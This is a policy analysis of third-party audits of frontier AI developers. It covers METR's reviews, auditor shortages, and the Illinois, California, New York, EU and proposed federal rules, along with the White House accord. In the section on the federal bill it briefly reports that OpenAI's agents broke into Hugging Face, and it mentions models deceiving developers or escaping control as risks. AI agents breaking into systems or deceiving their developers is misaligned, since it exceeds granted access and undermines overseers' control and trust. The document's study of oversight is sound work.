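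Working with several companies at once could make METR less dependent on any one of them. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, by backlist, describes a project in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. If three companies agree to take part, a fourth may be embarrassed to refuse. But METR first gave each company a private report, and the company could then approve which of its non-public evidence was published.

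### The developers' position and the shortage of auditors

The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessments a supporting role because internal teams know their systems best. It says outsiders can check the developer's tests, apply their own methods, or provide knowledge the company lacks, for instance about biological weapons. The developer decides when to involve them and how deeply. Assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and developers should protect their training data and model weights.

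Anthropic's terms in late 2026 were much more generous than this. The case for minimum access is reasonable when a laboratory is repeating one well-defined test, but in a broader review it is hard to know in advance which information will be needed. METR discovered the problem with Anthropic's answer about training pressure because it could ask for more detail. If Anthropic had treated its first answer as all METR needed, the mistake would probably have stayed in the report.

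Even a developer that wants a thorough review may struggle to find someone to do it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few experts have both deep knowledge of a subject such as biology and the skill to draw out everything a model can do. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

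METR's November assessment gives a rough idea of the labour involved. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to 27.5 person-weeks, for one main question at one company. If a government wanted answers to ten questions of similar difficulty at each of five developers every year, auditors would need:

5 × 10 × 27.5 = 1,375 person-weeks

That is about 30 people working 46 weeks a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred full-time assessors exist, so this much work looks possible. It would still occupy most of the staff of an organisation of METR's size, and a full audit of each company would need far more people, including specialists in security and computer hardware.

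The shortage also makes independence harder. People who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have often worked with, studied with or befriended the people who build them. A strict rule against such ties, like the ones for accountants, would exclude some of the few people who can do the job now. Until more auditors are trained, it may be more realistic to make them disclose their ties, have a second team check their work, and let someone other than the developer choose them.

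## Frontier audits enter law and public pledges, 2025 to 2026

METR could review Anthropic and OpenAI only because both companies agreed. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that will require yearly audits of the largest developers starting in 2028. Other governments settled for disclosure, rules for auditors or voluntary promises.

### Disclosure laws and the European code

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Both cover models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and place most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in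 New York.

Neither law requires an audit. The framework has to describe how the company uses outsiders to assess risks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the company writes this commitment itself. It could apparently comply by describing a very small role for outsiders.

The European Union asks for somewhat more. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet the AI Act's rules. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess any model that could cause harm on a very large scale. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. As long as qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exception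 could excuse many companies. The evaluators also test only the model, so they may never learn what managers did with the results.

### The Illinois audit

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The state House had passed it 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

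Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as versions of one template. The Illinois law has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as the other two. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A model that marked down women's job applications at thousands of firms would not meet this definition.

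From 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Several law firms say that the audit covers the whole law, but the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits it to Section 10, which requires a large developer to:

- publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, among them risk thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of models inside the company
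- publish a report with each new model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework

The ban on misleading statements makes the audit somewhat broader than a check on whether the company followed its framework. An auditor might have to consider a public statement like Anthropic's about how much AI had sped up its research. The company would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

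The duties to report incidents and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor need not check them.

The auditor must say whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. Checking this could help with the problem of many hands. The report must also name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

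An auditor may find it hard to judge anyone's real power from documents. The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The law does not mention interviews or tests of the company's models. The company can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision that gives the state an explicit right to the full version. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, might therefore not see a paragraph describing a violation. Legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some full reports,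 though, since they exempted any it holds from public records requests.

The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion. A company can be fined for having no audit, misleading the public or breaking its own framework, but ignoring the auditor's recommendations is not in itself grounds for a fine.

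The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so the public may not see the first report until late 2028 or later.

### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California decided to regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026.

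California's SB 813 creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI. By 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply, what expertise and independence they need, and when to withdraw recognition. An IVO can take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. It must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but not on what it found at any company. The law states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California.

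Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have set up a state commission on AI standards, but the enacted law does not. Some summaries still say it does, including one that GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) prints above the enacted text. In one draft, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written minimum standards for compliance with state law and more advanced ones based on best practice. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed amendments in August that removed both the commission and the state's standards.

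Those amendments removed much of what an auditor would have needed. The agency will still consult working groups about standards, but each IVO applicant proposes its own tests and methods. Two IVOs could therefore assess the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both remain IVOs.

The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules for registered auditors:

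- They cannot audit their own work, or a company in which they have an interest that could affect their judgement.
- They cannot assign someone who was responsible for the audited work at the company in the previous 12 months.
- They must tell the company what they could not examine, and keep their evidence for at least ten years.
- They cannot punish employees who report them for breaking the rules.

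Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register. But registration mostly requires supplying information, and auditors don't have to pass an examination. The legislature also weakened one of the independence rules. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work there later still has a reason to be lenient.

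Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's rules, which should make it easier for the big accountancy firms to enter the market. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, supported the bill in 2025, and its founder testified that the bill could strengthen trust in auditing. The company would benefit from that trust, and a register might discourage cheaper competitors.

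Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that the California laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". That seems fair, because the audit report goes to the company that commissioned it, and AB 1405 does not require the company to show it to anyone else.

Virginia has so far only ordered a study of whether to license IVOs. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects the state's legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators in Illinois and California.

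### Federal proposals

Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee IVOs, which large frontier developers would hire for audits.

A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out a system in more detail. Its text of 22 July divides developers by their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous three years:

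| | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework |
| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

These thresholds would cover some companies that Illinois's do not. A start-up that had spent $4 billion on AI but earned $100 million a year would count as large under the bill, but Illinois would not require it to have an audit.

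The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, although the auditor would have an explicit right to see staff and systems. The IVO's task is different, because it would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. It would work like this:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended corrections.
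3. The IVO has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department the main findings and the opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

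Sending the report to the company and the government at the same time would prevent the company from negotiating changes before the government saw it. Officials could also demand the unredacted version. Both provisions are large improvements on Illinois and on the voluntary reviews.

The rules are weakest between a bad report and an emergency. A developer that replied on time but refused to make the corrections would not clearly break any of these rules. The bill leaves the question of when corrections become compulsory to later regulations. Fines would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million.

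The federal bill also defines reportable incidents more broadly. The Illinois law requires a company to report the loss of control of a model, or the theft of its weights, only if somebody is killed or hurt. The federal bill has no such condition, so it would probably have required a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently without injuring anyone. The Illinois law might not have required one unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

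CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, then before Congress. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. In late October the Transparency Coalition still described federal law in this area as something for the future.

If Congress passes an audit law, Illinois may let developers follow it instead of the state law, but only if the federal requirements for audits and incident reports are at least roughly as strict.

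### The White House accord

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that deadlines followed on 3 December, after a meeting with the government's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

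The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, even if the auditor never reported anything. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for their controls.

The accord could still be useful. It is much quicker than the Illinois law, and outsiders can ask each company in January whom it has hired. The table compares it with the other measures:

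| Measure | Who answers | To whom | Account | Standard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | State officials and the public | The company's own framework and reports | Mainly the company's own framework | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | European Commission | The company's reports, with some outside evaluations of models | The code, under which companies set their own limits for acceptable risk | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
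| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Attorney general, emergency agency and the public | Yearly audit, redacted by the company | Section 10, mainly the company's own framework | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | Government Operations Agency | Information about the auditors and their methods | Rules for auditors, some still to be written | Loss of IVO status or registration |
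| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large and very large developers | Department of Commerce, and federal and state attorneys general | Yearly audit; for the largest, an assessment at least every six months | The company's framework; for the largest, whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Fines of up to $1 million a day; emergency suspension |
| White House accord | Six companies | A committee of each company's board | An external audit with no completion date | The company's own minimum standards | None specified |

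### Own promises or an outside standard

Suppose a developer's framework says it will not release a model that scores above 95% on a test about biological weapons. A model scores 94%, and the company releases it. An Illinois auditor could confirm that the company had followed its framework, but would have no clear grounds to object that the limit was far too high.

One reason to begin this way is that experts disagree on where such limits should be, and an auditor can check whether a company keeps its written promises before they agree. Publication also lets critics compare companies. The framework must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards, so companies could gradually adopt better standards as they develop.

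But the penalties give companies a reason to promise little. A developer breaks the law if it promises six months of testing and does five, but not if it promises one week and does one week. A company can also lower its own standard at any time, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. New York City's hiring law had a similar weakness because it set no minimum ratio.

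A New York State Senate bill would add a yearly outside audit to the RAISE Act. Here too, the auditor would verify that a company is following its own framework.

The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would have an outside standard. A company's safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. The simplest way to apply this is:

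anticipated benefit > probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe

If a model is likely to bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model passes as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 2%. On this reading, the government would accept a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, a risk few people would accept from an airline or a nuclear power station.

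The calculation also depends on two numbers that nobody can measure well, and the developer has an interest in a high estimate of the benefits. The people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk. Whittlestone and colleagues warned in 2019 against leaving such choices to cost-benefit analysis.

A more promising provision of the bill orders the Department of Commerce to write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. A specific rule about who may copy a model's weights, for instance, would give an auditor something definite to check. Bogen told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a defined set of expectations.

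### Protection from lawsuits

An early version of SB 813 would have rewarded companies that volunteered for certification. A court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its model held certification from an approved private body when the harm occurred (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The injured person could have tried to rebut this presumption, but probably without seeing most of the evidence the certifier had seen.

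The legislature dropped this presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. This is a sensible compromise, because a careful company can still cite its audit in court, and the injured person can argue that the audit was shallow or examined the wrong thing. However, companies have less reason to volunteer for an audit than they would have had under the presumption.

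Some companies may see an audit as a legal danger. Cooley, a law firm that advises clients on audits, warns that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, which for the public is one of their main uses. Cooley also suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. Auditors may therefore face disputes over access to safety documents that lawyers helped prepare.

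The FRONTIER Act would bar lawsuits against a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from the IVO's wilful misconduct. Plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than in most civil cases.

Some protection is reasonable, because an organisation with a few dozen employees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work if it had to. But this immunity would cover even a grossly careless audit. The government could still withdraw the IVO's licence, and would have to if a model the IVO had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. This rule gives IVOs a reason to be strict, but it may also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

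### The choice of auditor

Developers choose their own auditors under the Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord, and the first two also let them pay the auditor directly. None of the three assigns auditors or pays them from a central fund, both of which the Gujarat experiment did.

Illinois forbids a company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. That would rule out an auditor who owned shares in the company, but it might not rule out one who also sold the company consulting services or one who, like METR, accepted free use of the company's models. The law does not require companies to change auditors periodically, nor does it stop them from replacing a critical auditor with a more agreeable one, as X was free to do under the EU's platform rules.

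The FRONTIER Act limits the choice to IVOs that have shown the government that they are independent of the AI industry. It also lets officials order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. If officials ordered these often and without warning, the extra assessments would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The bill lets officials decide how often to order them, and they would need enough skilled people to do the checking.

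Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to considerably shrink the already small pool of auditors, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience. A shortage could make auditors harder to pressure, since an auditor that lost a client would soon find another. But it would also make a bad auditor harder to replace, and a government might hesitate to withdraw the licence of one of the few organisations able to do the work.
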